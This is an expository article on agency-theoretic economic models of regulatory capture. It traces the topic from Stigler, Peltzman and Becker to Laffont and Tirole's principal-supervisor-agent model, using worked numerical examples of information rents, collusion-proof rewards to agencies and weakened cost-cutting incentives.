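# Agency-theoretic models of regulatory capture by organized interest groups

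## What is regulatory capture, and how did economists first explain it?

Governments create agencies to oversee industries such as railroads, banking, medicines and air travel, usually in the name of the public. Regulatory capture occurs when an interest group's influence repeatedly steers an agency's decisions toward that group and away from the public purpose. The group is most often the regulated industry itself, though a labor union or a campaigning organization can also capture an agency. Since about 1990, economists have modeled capture as a problem of hidden information. The agency learns things about an industry that the government cannot observe directly, and the industry wants some of them to stay hidden. These models grew out of work written mostly between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s, which made almost no use of this kind of hidden information.

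Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add a condition to the definition: the industry must intend the shift and act to bring it about. This helps distinguish capture from bribery and lobbying. Bribery is narrower, since a bribe is an explicit, illegal payment that may buy a single permit without affecting the agency's other decisions, while capture is a pattern and doesn't require a bribe. In the book's closing chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter judge that outright purchase of regulators is the exception in the United States and that implicit deals, through campaign contributions or later jobs, are much more typical. Lobbying is only an attempt to influence the agency. It may fail, or it may succeed by telling the agency something true and useful, in which case policy moves toward the industry without moving away from the public purpose.

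People most often confuse regulatory capture with a policy they merely dislike. Every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so anyone who looks for a winner with a trade association will find one. A firm's gain from a regulation is therefore very weak evidence of capture.

### Diagnosing capture

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to state a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn. The person should then show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry acted on purpose and was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

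The public interest has long been hard to define. In an interview with ProMarket, Carpenter proposed using the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This standard is workable, but it misses cases where an industry got the statute it wanted, so that an agency serves the industry by following the law exactly.

Most allegations of capture fail because they do not show action and intent. The older literature often cites an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the new commission would come around to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter is a forecast by an interested party and proves nothing about what the commission did. The evidence is even weaker for the Federal Radio Commission, which refused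 to widen the broadcast band in 1927. Later writers attributed the refusal to the quiet influence of established stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report that a re-examination of the record found essentially no evidence for this, and that every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into American air travel, probably comes closest to passing the whole test, but even there firm proof of action and intent is lacking.

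The test will miss some real cases of capture because intent is hard to document. Its inventors admit this, but they accept it because they think observers now find capture far too often.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a regulation brings benefits of 100 and costs of 60. If capture destroys 15 of the benefits, the public is still 25 better off than with no regulation, and the capture is "weak." If capture destroys 50, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation, and the capture is "strong." Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare, so evidence of capture does not by itself justify abolishing a regulation. Capture can also lead to either more regulation or less. An industry may want rules that keep competitors out, or it may want the agency to stop enforcing costly rules. They call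 the second kind "corrosive" capture and think it is now more common.

### A roof, a roofer and a surveyor

Four terms from the economics of hidden information recur throughout the subject, and an ordinary household repair is enough to introduce them.

A homeowner has a leaking roof. The repair costs the roofer $2,000 in time and materials if the damage is slight and $5,000 if it is serious. The roofer has inspected the roof and knows which it is, but the owner doesn't. She needs the roof fixed before winter, so she offers $5,000, because the roofer would refuse a lower offer if the damage were serious. If the damage is slight, the roofer earns $3,000 above cost. This gain is called an **information rent**, which a firm keeps because the person paying doesn't know its type (in this case, its cost).

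So the owner hires a surveyor to inspect the roof and report back. The owner is the **principal**, for whom the work is done. The roofer is the **agent**, who knows more about the job than she does. The surveyor is the **supervisor**, who gathers information about the agent for the principal. In regulation, the principal is the legislature (Congress, in the American models), the supervisor is the regulatory agency, and the agent is the regulated firm, not the agency, despite the similar names. An honest report of slight damage costs the roofer $3,000, so he would pay up to that much for the surveyor's silence.

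The economists who first explained regulatory capture began by asking why an industry would have more political influence than its own customers, and they did not use agency models to answer that question.

### Small groups with large stakes

Most of the economists who first explained regulatory capture relied on reasoning from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Imagine five firms that sell a product to ten million households. A rule that keeps out new competitors would leave each household $2 a year worse off, for a total loss of $20 million. The firms would gain $15 million, or $3 million each. The remaining $5 million is the *deadweight cost*, the value lost because people buy less of the product at the higher price.

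Suppose that a campaign for the rule costs $1 million. A single firm could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $2 million ahead in the first year. A household can save at most $2 by fighting the rule, which is worth less than the time it would take to learn that the rule exists. Economists call this rational ignorance, an idea they owe to Anthony Downs. Even a household that knows about the rule has little reason to contribute to a counter-campaign, because if others pay for one and win, it enjoys the lower price anyway. This free-rider problem also affects the five firms, but less severely. Posner argued in *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) that in a small group, one member's refusal to contribute can make the whole effort fail, and a member who expects the others to quit if he does will tend to keep contributing.

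The rule in this example may pass even though it wastes money and hurts millions of people for every one it benefits.

### Stigler's market for regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this logic to regulatory agencies and laws. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) proposed that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and have it designed and run for their own benefit. He treated regulation as a product with buyers, sellers and a price, whereas most economists at the time saw it as a remedy for market failure.

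An industry can seek four benefits from the state's power to coerce: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of rivals, restrictions on substitutes and help for complements (butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed and bread encouraged), and legally enforced price-fixing. Powerful industries often pass up cash, even though it looks like the best of these. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the industry. Stigler argued that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it drew into refining. Control over entry avoids this problem by keeping newcomers out. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

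In return, the industry offers political parties the votes and resources they need. The resources include campaign contributions, fund-raising by businessmen and jobs for party workers. Stigler guessed that this exchange also explains why so many politicians are lawyers. Everyone employs lawyers, so an industry can conveniently reward a congressman by hiring his law firm, "whereas a physician would have to be given bribes."

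Stigler thought there were limits to what an industry could get from regulation. Politics gives small firms more weight than the market does. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Public procedures also cause delays and give outsiders a say.

Stigler then looked for evidence, first in the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were beginning to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana had rules that plainly favored the railroads. They let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, and so did not compete with the railroad, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more. He also ran a regression of each state's limit on the number of trucks on farms (farmers would want heavy trucks allowed), the average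 length of a railroad haul (trucks threatened railroads mainly on short hauls) and the share of highways with a good surface. For four-wheel trucks, all three were related to the limit in the direction he expected, and together they accounted for half of the variation among the 48 states. Each extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit almost 2,900 pounds higher. For six-wheel trucks, the three factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, and the effect of road quality was too imprecisely estimated to support a conclusion.

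The pattern is real, but it does not show that the railroads caused it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe another explanation, which they credit to Carpenter. States with long rail hauls may be thinly populated, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so a legislature that cared only about safety could have produced the same correlation. The Texas and Louisiana rules are harder to explain this way and are perhaps the best evidence in Stigler's article, though they come from only two states.

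Stigler also tested his theory on occupational licensing. A license keeps competitors out, so he expected states to license an occupation earlier where it made up a larger share of the workforce and was more concentrated in big cities, where its members could organize more easily. He checked eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians. Nine coefficients were statistically significant, all with the sign he expected, but more than half were not significant. The two factors explained a third of the variation for veterinarians and less than one percent for embalmers. When he pooled the occupations, only city concentration mattered. Stigler called the results "not robust."

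Stigler also compared licensed with unlicensed professions in 1960 and found higher average incomes among the licensed, $8,741 against $5,768. But a license that restricts entry ought to raise incomes, so the gap could as easily be an effect of licensing as a cause of it. Stigler assumed the gap existed before licensing. Carrigan and Coglianese observe that a public-interest explanation is also possible here, since a state that used licensing to protect customers from incompetent practitioners would sensibly begin where there were the most practitioners and customers.

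### Peltzman's politician and Becker's pressure groups

Stigler's market has a single winning bidder. Sam Peltzman, his Chicago colleague, wrote the argument down as mathematics and found that the winner cannot take everything. The regulator in Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, is a politician who wants the largest possible net majority,

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here N is the number of voters, n is the number whom the politician favors, f is the chance that a favored voter supports him, and h is the chance that one of the others, who pay for the favor, opposes him. Enlarging the favored group adds potential supporters but reduces the gain per head, which lowers f. When voters struggle to see how a policy affects them, the politician must concentrate its benefits to get noticed, but he can safely spread its costs. Both effects favor small winning groups, as Stigler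 had thought. His other reason, that large groups are expensive to organize, is less secure. In Peltzman's algebra, higher organizing costs have opposing effects, so Stigler's conclusion needs an extra assumption about which effect is stronger.

For an agency that sets a price, the problem becomes a choice of the price p, with the industry's profit π depending on it. Higher profit wins support from producers and a higher price loses support from consumers. The politician raises the price until the two balance:

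−M_p = M_π · π′(p)

The left side is the support lost when the price rises a little. The right side is the support gained per dollar of profit, multiplied by the extra profit from the rise. A perfect cartel would choose the price that maximizes profit, where π′(p) is zero and a small price change hardly affects profit. Consumers still care about the price there, so a small cut wins their support and loses almost no producer support. The politician will therefore always make that cut.

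As an invented example, suppose an industry sells 10 − m units when it charges a markup of m dollars over cost. Its profit is m(10 − m), which peaks at $25 when the markup is $5. Suppose also that each dollar of profit brings one unit of political support, and that consumer opposition equals m². Raising the markup from $4 to $5 adds one unit of support and nine of opposition, so no one seeking votes would do it. Support minus opposition is greatest at a markup of $2.50, where profit is $18.75, three quarters of the cartel's maximum.

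Peltzman predicted from this that regulators would favor producers in depressions and consumers in booms. He also predicted that politicians would gain most from regulating industries that are either highly competitive or naturally monopolistic, because they gain less from moving a price that is already between the competitive and monopoly levels. This might explain why American governments regulated both telephones and taxicabs, but he conceded that it does not explain why they left so many competitive retail and manufacturing trades unregulated.

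Gary Becker, also at Chicago, shifted attention from the politician to the groups themselves. In his 1983 model, each group spends resources on political pressure, and the outcome depends on how efficiently each group produces pressure, how much influence extra pressure brings, how many people each group contains, and how large the deadweight cost is. Deadweight cost is the important addition because it limits favors. In the earlier example, the five firms gain $15 million while households lose $20 million. If the rule were more wasteful and households lost $30 million for the same $15 million gain, the households would have more reason to resist, and the firms would have no more reason to push. A policy that corrects a market failure has an advantage because its winners gain more than its losers lose. Becker's model could therefore explain both useful regulation and favors to the powerful.

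### Where the early theories fall short

Posner, a law professor sympathetic to Stigler, thought the economic theory was the best available but complained that it was "spongy" because almost any observation could be reconciled with it. The theory would seem to predict regulation mainly in industries with few enough producers to organize but too many to run a cartel privately. Yet governments also regulate farming, which has a vast number of producers, and local telephone service, which has very few. Posner noted that the theory's defenders could explain each exception after the fact, for example by saying that a monopolist may still want protection from substitutes or that a large industry has more votes.

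Even the free-rider argument is less decisive than it looks. Posner compared an industry of 10 firms that each give $1,000 to a lobbying fund with an industry of 10,000 firms. The larger industry could never collect $1,000 from every firm, but it needs only $1 from each to match the fund. Similarly, the ten million households in the earlier example could pay for a $1 million counter-campaign with ten cents each. They usually don't, which gives the theory some support. But the theory doesn't specify when a group becomes too large to act, so it cannot predict which industries will win.

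Later events also counted against Stigler's theory. Carrigan and Coglianese note that within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, and had adopted new environmental and consumer rules over industry's objections. Peltzman describes one of these reversals in Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues' *George Stigler 50 Years Later*. In 1971 he sat on a White House committee considering whether to deregulate railroads and trucking. The truckers and their union lobbied hard against it, while the railroads and shippers, who stood to gain, hardly lobbied at all. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee that most districts had a few truckers and a union local, and the project died. In 1975, as president, Ford made this deregulation his economic advisers' highest priority, and it became law within five years.

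Olson's and Stigler's theories explain what happened in 1971 rather well. To explain what happened in 1975, Peltzman has to add inflation and the rising cost to the Treasury of a bankrupt railroad. He concludes that capture theory is most useful for explaining how agencies behave once they exist, and that economists still lack a good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

Another objection is that these theories assume politicians are self-interested maximizers, as Peltzman put it in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), while some officials join an agency because they believe in its mission. Carrigan and Coglianese warn that these officials' conduct can look like capture from outside. For example, an inspector with limited time has good reason to go easy on firms with a long record of compliance and focus on newcomers, even though this favors incumbents.

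Carrigan and Coglianese also point out that Stigler made little effort to distinguish legislators from the officials who run agencies. This weakness matters more than the others for what economists did next. In Stigler's account, the political party sells regulation and the agency merely delivers it. Peltzman likewise treated control over regulation as if it rested on direct voting, which he said he did for simplicity. Neither account gives the agency any influence of its own. If Congress wants to favor an industry, the industry can deal with Congress and has no need to capture the agency. If Congress does not want to, it is unclear how the agency could favor the industry anyway, since it must ask the appropriations committees for money every year.

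Posner came close to explaining why an agency has favors of its own to give when he observed that supervising agencies takes a legislature time, and more of it as the legislature's business grows. But he did not say what an agency might know that an industry would pay to keep from Congress. If an owner could see her roof from the ground, the roofer would have no reason to pay the surveyor to keep quiet about it. Likewise, an agency has a favor of its own to give only if it knows something its political masters cannot see. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole started from that assumption in 1991.

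## How does an agency-theoretic model describe capture?

Laffont and Tirole's account of regulation grew out of Tirole's earlier work on supervision inside organizations. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1986, Tirole (1985) studied what happens in a chain of principal, supervisor and agent when the supervisor and the agent make a deal behind the principal's back. He concluded that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Jean Tirole* (2014), its account of his Nobel-winning work in economics, calls this the first formal game-theoretic analysis of collusion in hierarchies.

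In the leaking roof example, when the damage is slight, the surveyor's silence is worth $3,000 to the roofer because the owner then pays him $5,000 instead of $2,000. He can't safely hand over cash, so he offers free work on the surveyor's house. The surveyor values this work at only 80 cents for each dollar it costs him, so his best offer is worth $2,400 to her. The owner can outbid him by promising the surveyor a bonus of just over $2,400 for proof that the damage is slight. With that proof, the owner saves $3,000 on the repair, or nearly $600 after paying the bonus.

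*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole 1988; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991) applied this reasoning to a regulated monopoly. Its model became a standard way to think about capture. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó 2006), a review of the field, uses a three-tier model of this kind to open "the black box of influence and regulatory discretion." Laffont and Tirole's model mainly adds effort to the roof example. The roofer's cost depended only on the damage, but a firm can also cut its costs by working at it, which makes its bills hard to interpret.

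### The firm, the agency and Congress

The firm produces a quantity q at a cost of

C = (β − e)q

Here β describes the firm's technology and e is the effort its managers put into cutting costs. An efficient firm has a low β and an inefficient firm has a high one. The gap between the two is Δβ, and the probability that the firm is efficient is ν. Effort is unpleasant for the managers, and ψ(e) is the amount of money that would just compensate them for it. Each extra unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last. Congress covers the firm's cost, collects its revenue and pays it a fee t on top. The firm's gain is therefore

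U = t − ψ(e)

and it will refuse any terms that make U negative.

Congress can observe the firm's cost and output, but not its efficiency parameter β or its effort e. A high cost might therefore come from an inefficient firm that tried hard or from an efficient firm that didn't.

The agency has the time and expertise to find out more. Its investigation reveals β with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. An agency that has learned β can prove it to Congress, or it can hide the proof and claim that the investigation failed, but it cannot forge proof. Economists call such information **hard evidence**. Laffont and Tirole treat p as fixed, as if the agency's budget for investigations determined it, and they assume that the firm knows what the agency has found.

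The agency cares about its own income, s, and needs at least s* to do the job. Congress wants to maximize the combined welfare of consumers, the firm and the agency, but it dislikes paying the firm or the agency more than it must because taxes distort the economy. Raising a dollar of public money costs society 1 + λ dollars, and econometric studies put λ at about 0.3 for the United States.

First, the firm learns its type and the agency receives whatever information it will have. Congress then announces how its payments to each will depend on the cost, the output and the agency's report. The agency and the firm may then make a secret agreement, called a **side contract**. Finally, the agency reports, the firm produces, and Congress pays.

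### What silence is worth to the firm

A small example shows how large the temptation is. Suppose the firm makes a single unit (q = 1), so its cost is β − e. Let ψ(e) = e²/2, with all amounts in millions of dollars. An efficient firm has β = 2 and an inefficient one has β = 2.5, so Δβ = 0.5.

If Congress knew β, it would ask either type for an effort of 1, the level at which saving one more dollar burdens the managers as much as losing a dollar would. It would pay a fee of 0.5, just enough to compensate for the effort, so the firm would earn no rent.

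If Congress doesn't know β, it has to offer terms that an inefficient firm will accept. Say it asks such a firm for an effort of 0.885. The firm's cost is then 1.615, and its fee must be ψ(0.885), or about 0.391. But an efficient firm can bring its cost to 1.615 with an effort of only 0.385, because its better technology does the rest. That effort is worth about 0.074. By posing as inefficient, the firm would collect a fee of 0.391 for 0.074 worth of effort and keep the difference, about 0.317. This is its information rent, and the general formula is

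Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm. In the example it works out to 0.5e − 0.125.

Because Congress can't stop the efficient firm from posing as inefficient, it offers a second contract that makes posing no more profitable than being honest. This contract calls for an effort of 1 and pays a fee of 0.817, which covers the effort and leaves the firm the same rent of 0.317 that it would get by posing. Congress pays about 1.82 in cost and fee together, compared with about 2.01 if the efficient firm posed as inefficient and 1.5 with full information.

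Congress would choose e = 0.885 if half of all firms were efficient, λ were 0.3 and nobody could influence the agency. It would choose less than 1 because an efficient firm's rent grows with e, reaching 0.375 at e = 1.

What the agency reports can take this rent away, but only in one of four possible situations:

| Type of firm | What the agency found | Probability | Firm's rent if the agency is honest | Firm's rent if the agency claims to know nothing |
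|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | Proof of its type | pν | 0 | 0.317 |
| Efficient | Nothing | (1 − p)ν | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| Inefficient | Nothing | (1 − p)(1 − ν) | 0 | 0 |
| Inefficient | Proof of its type | p(1 − ν) | 0 | 0 |

The firm's stake is the difference between the last two columns. An inefficient firm earns no rent either way, so it has no reason to pay for silence. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences puts it, a manager doesn't mind revealing that the task is difficult. An agency that found nothing has no proof to hide, so the firm would pay only an agency that has found it to be efficient. If half of firms are efficient and half of investigations succeed, the agency finds this in one case out of four.

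A firm would pay to hide its own efficiency because evidence of it lowers what the firm can charge. For a safety regulator, the closest equivalent would be finding a defect that is expensive to fix. The firm would have no reason to pay an inspector who finds nothing wrong.

### What the firm can offer, and at what cost

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that "bribe" in this literature is shorthand for any compensation or favor. Laffont and Tirole list five ways in which a group can reward an agency:

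- **Money.** Bribes are possible but not common. Some gifts are even legal: a US Defense Department directive allowed gratuities that were part of the customary social exchanges between personal friends.
- **Future jobs.** Commissioners and staff may hope to work later for the regulated firms, for those firms' lawyers or for public-interest law firms.
- **Personal ties.** Officials tend to treat people they know and like kindly.
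- **Freedom from criticism.** Agencies value a quiet life, and an industry can provide one by not attacking the agency's management in public.
- **Support through elected officials.** A firm can help a few politicians who have influence over the agency. It can contribute to their campaigns, or it can bring them the votes and lobbying of its employees, shareholders, suppliers and the towns where it has plants.

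All of these are inefficient ways to pay someone. A bribe carries a risk of prosecution, an official would rather have the cash than the dinner, and doing favors for an industry may offend an official's sense of public service. Laffont and Tirole represent these inefficiencies with one number, the **transfer cost** λf. The firm must spend 1 + λf dollars to give the agency a benefit worth one dollar. If λf is 0.25, the firm spends $1.25 for each dollar of benefit, so the agency receives 80 cents of benefit per dollar spent, as in the roof example.

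The transfer cost also includes the cost of organizing the group, which Olson argued is lower for small groups. This cost is close to zero for a single firm but may be very large for consumers. If a group has n members and must spend a fixed sum f to collect from each, it can raise only its stake minus nf, and if nf exceeds the stake it can raise nothing. The law also affects transfer costs. An ethics act that restricts regulators' later employment raises them for firms, while public funding for consumer groups that take part in hearings lowers them for consumers.

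Treating these favors as one currency keeps the mathematics simple but hides differences between them. The model fits a job offer, which a firm makes deliberately, much better than it fits friendship. A firm can't decide to be liked, and a regulator who goes easy on an old friend may not be exchanging anything.

### The price of an honest report

Congress can protect itself by making honesty pay. Let s₁ be the agency's income when it proves that the firm is efficient, and s₀ its income when it says it found nothing. An agency that hides its proof gives up s₁ − s₀. To make up for this loss, the firm would have to spend (1 + λf)(s₁ − s₀), and it will not do so if the rent it would save is no larger. The two have nothing to gain from a side contract as long as

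(1 + λf)(s₁ − s₀) ≥ Φ(e)

Economists call rules that satisfy this condition **collusion-proof**. Public money is costly, so Congress pays no more than the condition requires. It sets s₀ at the minimum, s*, and pays an agency with proof of efficiency

s₁ = s* + Φ(e)/(1 + λf)

In the example, the rent is 0.317 and λf is 0.25, so the agency must receive an extra 0.317/1.25, or about 0.254, for honestly reporting proof that the firm is efficient. If the agency hid that proof, the firm would have to spend the entire 0.317 to make up the lost reward. The agency receives nothing extra for proof that the firm is inefficient, because nobody would pay to suppress it.

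When the agency exposes an efficient firm, Congress saves 0.317 in rent and pays the agency 0.254 of it, or four fifths, as a reward. The share depends entirely on the transfer cost, λf. If the firm could pay the agency as easily as Congress can (λf = 0), the reward would equal the whole rent, and Congress would save nothing by learning that the firm was efficient. If λf were 1, the reward would fall to about 0.159. If the firm had no way to influence the agency, a flat salary would be enough. So a law that makes favors harder to deliver saves public money even if it never leads to a conviction, because Congress can pay the agency a smaller reward for reporting honestly.

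Few legislatures pay agencies a bounty for each finding. Laffont and Tirole point out that Congress can instead cut an agency's appropriations, change its jurisdiction, abolish it or hold embarrassing investigations. These powers could make an agency better off reporting its findings than concealing them. But they act on the agency as an organization, whereas the industry offers jobs and favors to individuals. A larger agency budget does little to compensate an official who has lost the chance of a later job in the industry. The model avoids this problem by treating the agency as a single person.

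### Why no bribe changes hands

In the model, Congress sets the agency's pay high enough that the firm never bribes it. Laffont and Tirole prove, rather than assume, that Congress loses nothing by limiting itself to such collusion-proof rules.

If a set of rules leads the firm to pay the agency a bribe worth 0.2 to the agency, the bribe costs the firm 0.25 when λf is 0.25. Without the bribe, Congress could leave both exactly as well off by paying the agency 0.2 more and the firm 0.25 less, which would save the 0.05 that the bribe wasted. The same swap works for a bribe of any size, so the best rules involve no bribes. To prove that such rules exist, Laffont and Tirole first work out the highest welfare that any rules could achieve, given that the firm and the agency will collude whenever it benefits both. They then construct a pair of contracts that reaches this level with no bribe and an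 honest report.

Capture still affects policy, because Congress has to pay the agency a reward or shrink the firm's rent to prevent it. A smaller rent reduces the firm's stake in capture, but it also weakens the firm's incentives to cut costs. Tirole compared visible collusion to the tip of an iceberg. The larger part consists of the rules and policies that exist only because collusion would otherwise occur. Laffont and Tirole therefore say that a group has power if its ability to organize changes the rules, whether or not it ever pays anyone. A group can even lose from this power, since the change in the rules may reduce its rent.

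This improves on looking for scandals, but it makes the theory difficult to test. The model predicts no bribes, no suspicious hires and an honest agency when Congress has responded well, and one would expect the same if the industry had never tried to influence the agency. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check whether the rules are stricter or clumsier where the industry has more to gain. Laffont and Tirole's paper contains no such test.

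### How safe are the assumptions?

The assumption most obviously open to criticism is that Congress is benevolent. Laffont and Tirole admit that this is an oversimplification, since interest groups influence legislators too. It also fits badly with their list of favors, because the elected officials through whom a firm may reward an agency are members of the Congress that is supposed to guard against such deals. They defend the assumption in three ways. They argue that studying the agency alone is a sensible first step, and that their method also works for a Congress with other goals, provided it still wants to control the outcome. Their most useful defense is that the "agency" could stand for a real agency together with the congressional committee that oversees it, and "Congress" for the rest of the legislature. This removes the conflict with the list of favors, though only if most legislators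 are outside the deal.

The assumption that Congress is benevolent also fails to explain why many laws restrict what regulators may do, for example by forbidding them to subsidize the firms they regulate. A benevolent Congress would never want such restrictions, because it could always decline to use a power that did harm. To explain them, a model needs a political principal with interests of its own.

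The model takes a generous view of Congress but assumes that the agency cares only about income. An official's sense of public service enters the model only by making favors less attractive. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Tirole later found it necessary to allow for officials who want to do the right thing. A selfish official needs tight control or strong incentives, while a public-spirited one should ideally be left free to act, but the principal often can't tell which kind it has hired.

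Another weak point is that no court will enforce a side contract. A regulator who goes easy on a firm today in the hope of a job in three years has to trust the firm to provide it. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) notes that such bargains depend on trust, reciprocity or repeated dealings. It still assumes they are enforced, and defends this as a simplification that gives an upper bound on what collusion can achieve. If so, the reward of 0.254 is more than Congress would need to pay. A regulator who thinks the firm has a 50% chance of keeping its word will value a promised dollar at 50 cents. For a firm that does intend to pay, this is equivalent to a transfer cost of 1, and the necessary reward falls to 0.159.

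Laffont and his coauthors also criticized models that simply assume a transfer cost. In Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort's *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, the cost arises because the supervisor dislikes risk, and the best contract matches that of a simple model with hard evidence and an assumed cost. So λf is a defensible shorthand, at least in that setting. The result doesn't establish the size of λf, though, and the 0.25 in the example is only an illustration.

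The model's results depend on the agency having hard evidence. Because the agency can't forge proof, it can't extort money from an inefficient firm by threatening to report it as efficient. Accounts and test results come close to hard evidence. A judgment that a reactor or a bank is "safe enough" is soft information, because an agency could state it either way without anyone being able to prove it wrong. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that a supervisor with soft information is useful only if it knows less than the agent does. A supervisor that knows the agent's cost exactly can coordinate perfectly with the agent, which makes its reports as worthless to the principal as those of a supervisor that knows nothing. The principal does best with a supervisor whose information is good but imperfect. In Laffont and Tirole's model, by contrast, an agency that knows the firm's type exactly is still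 valuable because it can prove what it knows. The absence of bribes in their model also depends on hard evidence. Laffont and Tirole show in the same paper that with soft information, Congress may do better to let one group of customers pay the firm to tell the truth when another group would pay it to lie.

They also assume that the firm knows what the agency found. They say this is only for simplicity, since an agency seeking a favor could show the firm the evidence. But the firm must also know how much the agency would lose by keeping quiet, and Congress may be able to hide this. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) study a criminal investigation in which the suspect can bribe the investigator to destroy evidence. They ask whether it helps to randomize the investigator's rewards, so that the suspect doesn't know how large a bribe to offer.

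The earlier figures show why random rewards might help. Suppose Congress secretly tosses a coin and promises the agency either nothing or just over 0.127, instead of always paying 0.254. Suppose also that the firm can make only one offer and the agency can't prove what Congress promised it. An offer of just over 0.127 would always buy the agency's silence, but it would cost the firm about 0.159 and leave it with about 0.159 of its rent. A token favor would cost almost nothing and buy silence half the time, which is worth the same to the firm on average. The firm therefore has no reason to offer more than the token favor, and the agency reports honestly half the time. When it does, Congress saves about 0.190 after paying the reward. That averages 0.095, compared with 0.063 when Congress always pays 0.254. Ortner and Chassang confirm that random rewards can help, but whether they are the best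 policy depends on what the suspect and the investigator already hide from each other, which the principal can't observe.

The fixed value of p is also questionable, because an agency can choose not to investigate. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes a payment in return for not monitoring at all. In the example, a reward of 0.254 is just enough to keep the agency from hiding a finding. But not investigating also saves the agency effort, so the firm can pay it less to skip the investigation than to hide a finding. Bac and Kucuksenel show that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at little expense. Where investigations are slow and expensive, a reward for honest reports may not be enough, and an agency that has no findings to hide may have agreed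 not to investigate.

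## Why would a government respond by weakening incentives and cutting discretion?

Congress can pay the agency less than 0.254 for an honest report if an efficient firm gains less by posing as inefficient. Congress can reduce that gain by asking less effort of inefficient firms. But this wastes money whenever the firm really is inefficient, so Congress has to weigh that waste against the smaller payment to the agency.

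### How far to weaken incentives

Laffont and Tirole write Congress's objective as

EW = p·W_FI + (1 − p)·W_AI(e) − pνλ·Φ(e)/(1 + λf)

EW is expected welfare, and e is still the effort that Congress asks of an inefficient firm when the agency has found nothing. The investigation succeeds with probability p. Congress then has full information, asks for the ideal effort and leaves no rent, so welfare in this case, W_FI, doesn't depend on e. The investigation fails with probability 1 − p, and welfare is then W_AI(e), which is net of the cost of an efficient firm's rent. The last term is the cost of the agency's reward, which Congress pays only for proof that a firm is efficient. Each dollar of reward costs society only λ, the loss from tax distortion, because the agency receives the dollar itself.

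Suppose Congress raises e slightly. If the firm is inefficient and the agency has found nothing, an extra unit of effort saves one unit of cost and burdens the managers by e, for a net saving of 1 − e. The saving is worth 1 + λ times as much to society because it reduces taxes. Against this, the efficient firm's rent grows by Δβ, and the agency's reward grows with it. At the best level of effort the gain and the loss are equal:

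(1 − p)(1 − ν)(1 + λ)(1 − e) = λν·Δβ·[(1 − p) + p/(1 + λf)]

If half of firms are efficient, half of investigations succeed and λ is 0.3, this becomes

1 − e = 0.115 × [1 + 1/(1 + λf)]

The threat of capture adds the fraction in the brackets. Without that threat, only the 1 would remain, which gives the earlier effort of 0.885.

| Situation | Effort asked of an inefficient firm | Efficient firm's rent if the agency finds nothing | Agency's reward for proof of efficiency |
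|---|---|---|---|
| Congress knows the firm's type | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody can influence the agency | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 |
| Favors are very wasteful (λf = 3) | 0.856 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Favors are slightly wasteful (λf = 0.25) | 0.792 | 0.271 | 0.217 |
| Favors waste nothing (λf = 0) | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

As favors become easier to deliver, Congress asks for less effort from the inefficient firm and still has to pay the agency more. When λf is 0.25, the efficient firm's ability to offer favors reduces its rent by 0.046, even though it never offers one. Congress pays about 2.022 in cost and fee for an inefficient firm, compared with 2.007 if nobody could influence the agency. In a version of the model where quantity can vary, consumers lose too, because the inefficient firm's higher cost raises the price.

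Economists call a contract's terms low-powered when the firm keeps little of what it saves. Under a fixed-price contract, a firm keeps every dollar it saves, whereas under a cost-plus contract it keeps none of its savings because the government reimburses whatever it spends. In the example, a firm that kept 79 cents of each dollar saved would choose an effort of 0.79. The threat of capture therefore lowers the amount an inefficient firm keeps from about 88 cents of each dollar saved to about 79, a modest step toward cost-plus.

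Most of the protection still comes from the reward. If Congress kept effort at 0.885 and relied on the reward alone, the threat of capture on a project of roughly $2 million would cost society about $19,000 on average. Choosing the best effort level as well reduces this to just under $18,000. The distortion grows when the agency's investigations succeed more often. If four in five succeeded, effort would fall to about 0.52, since Congress would often pay rewards and seldom have to use the weak contract.

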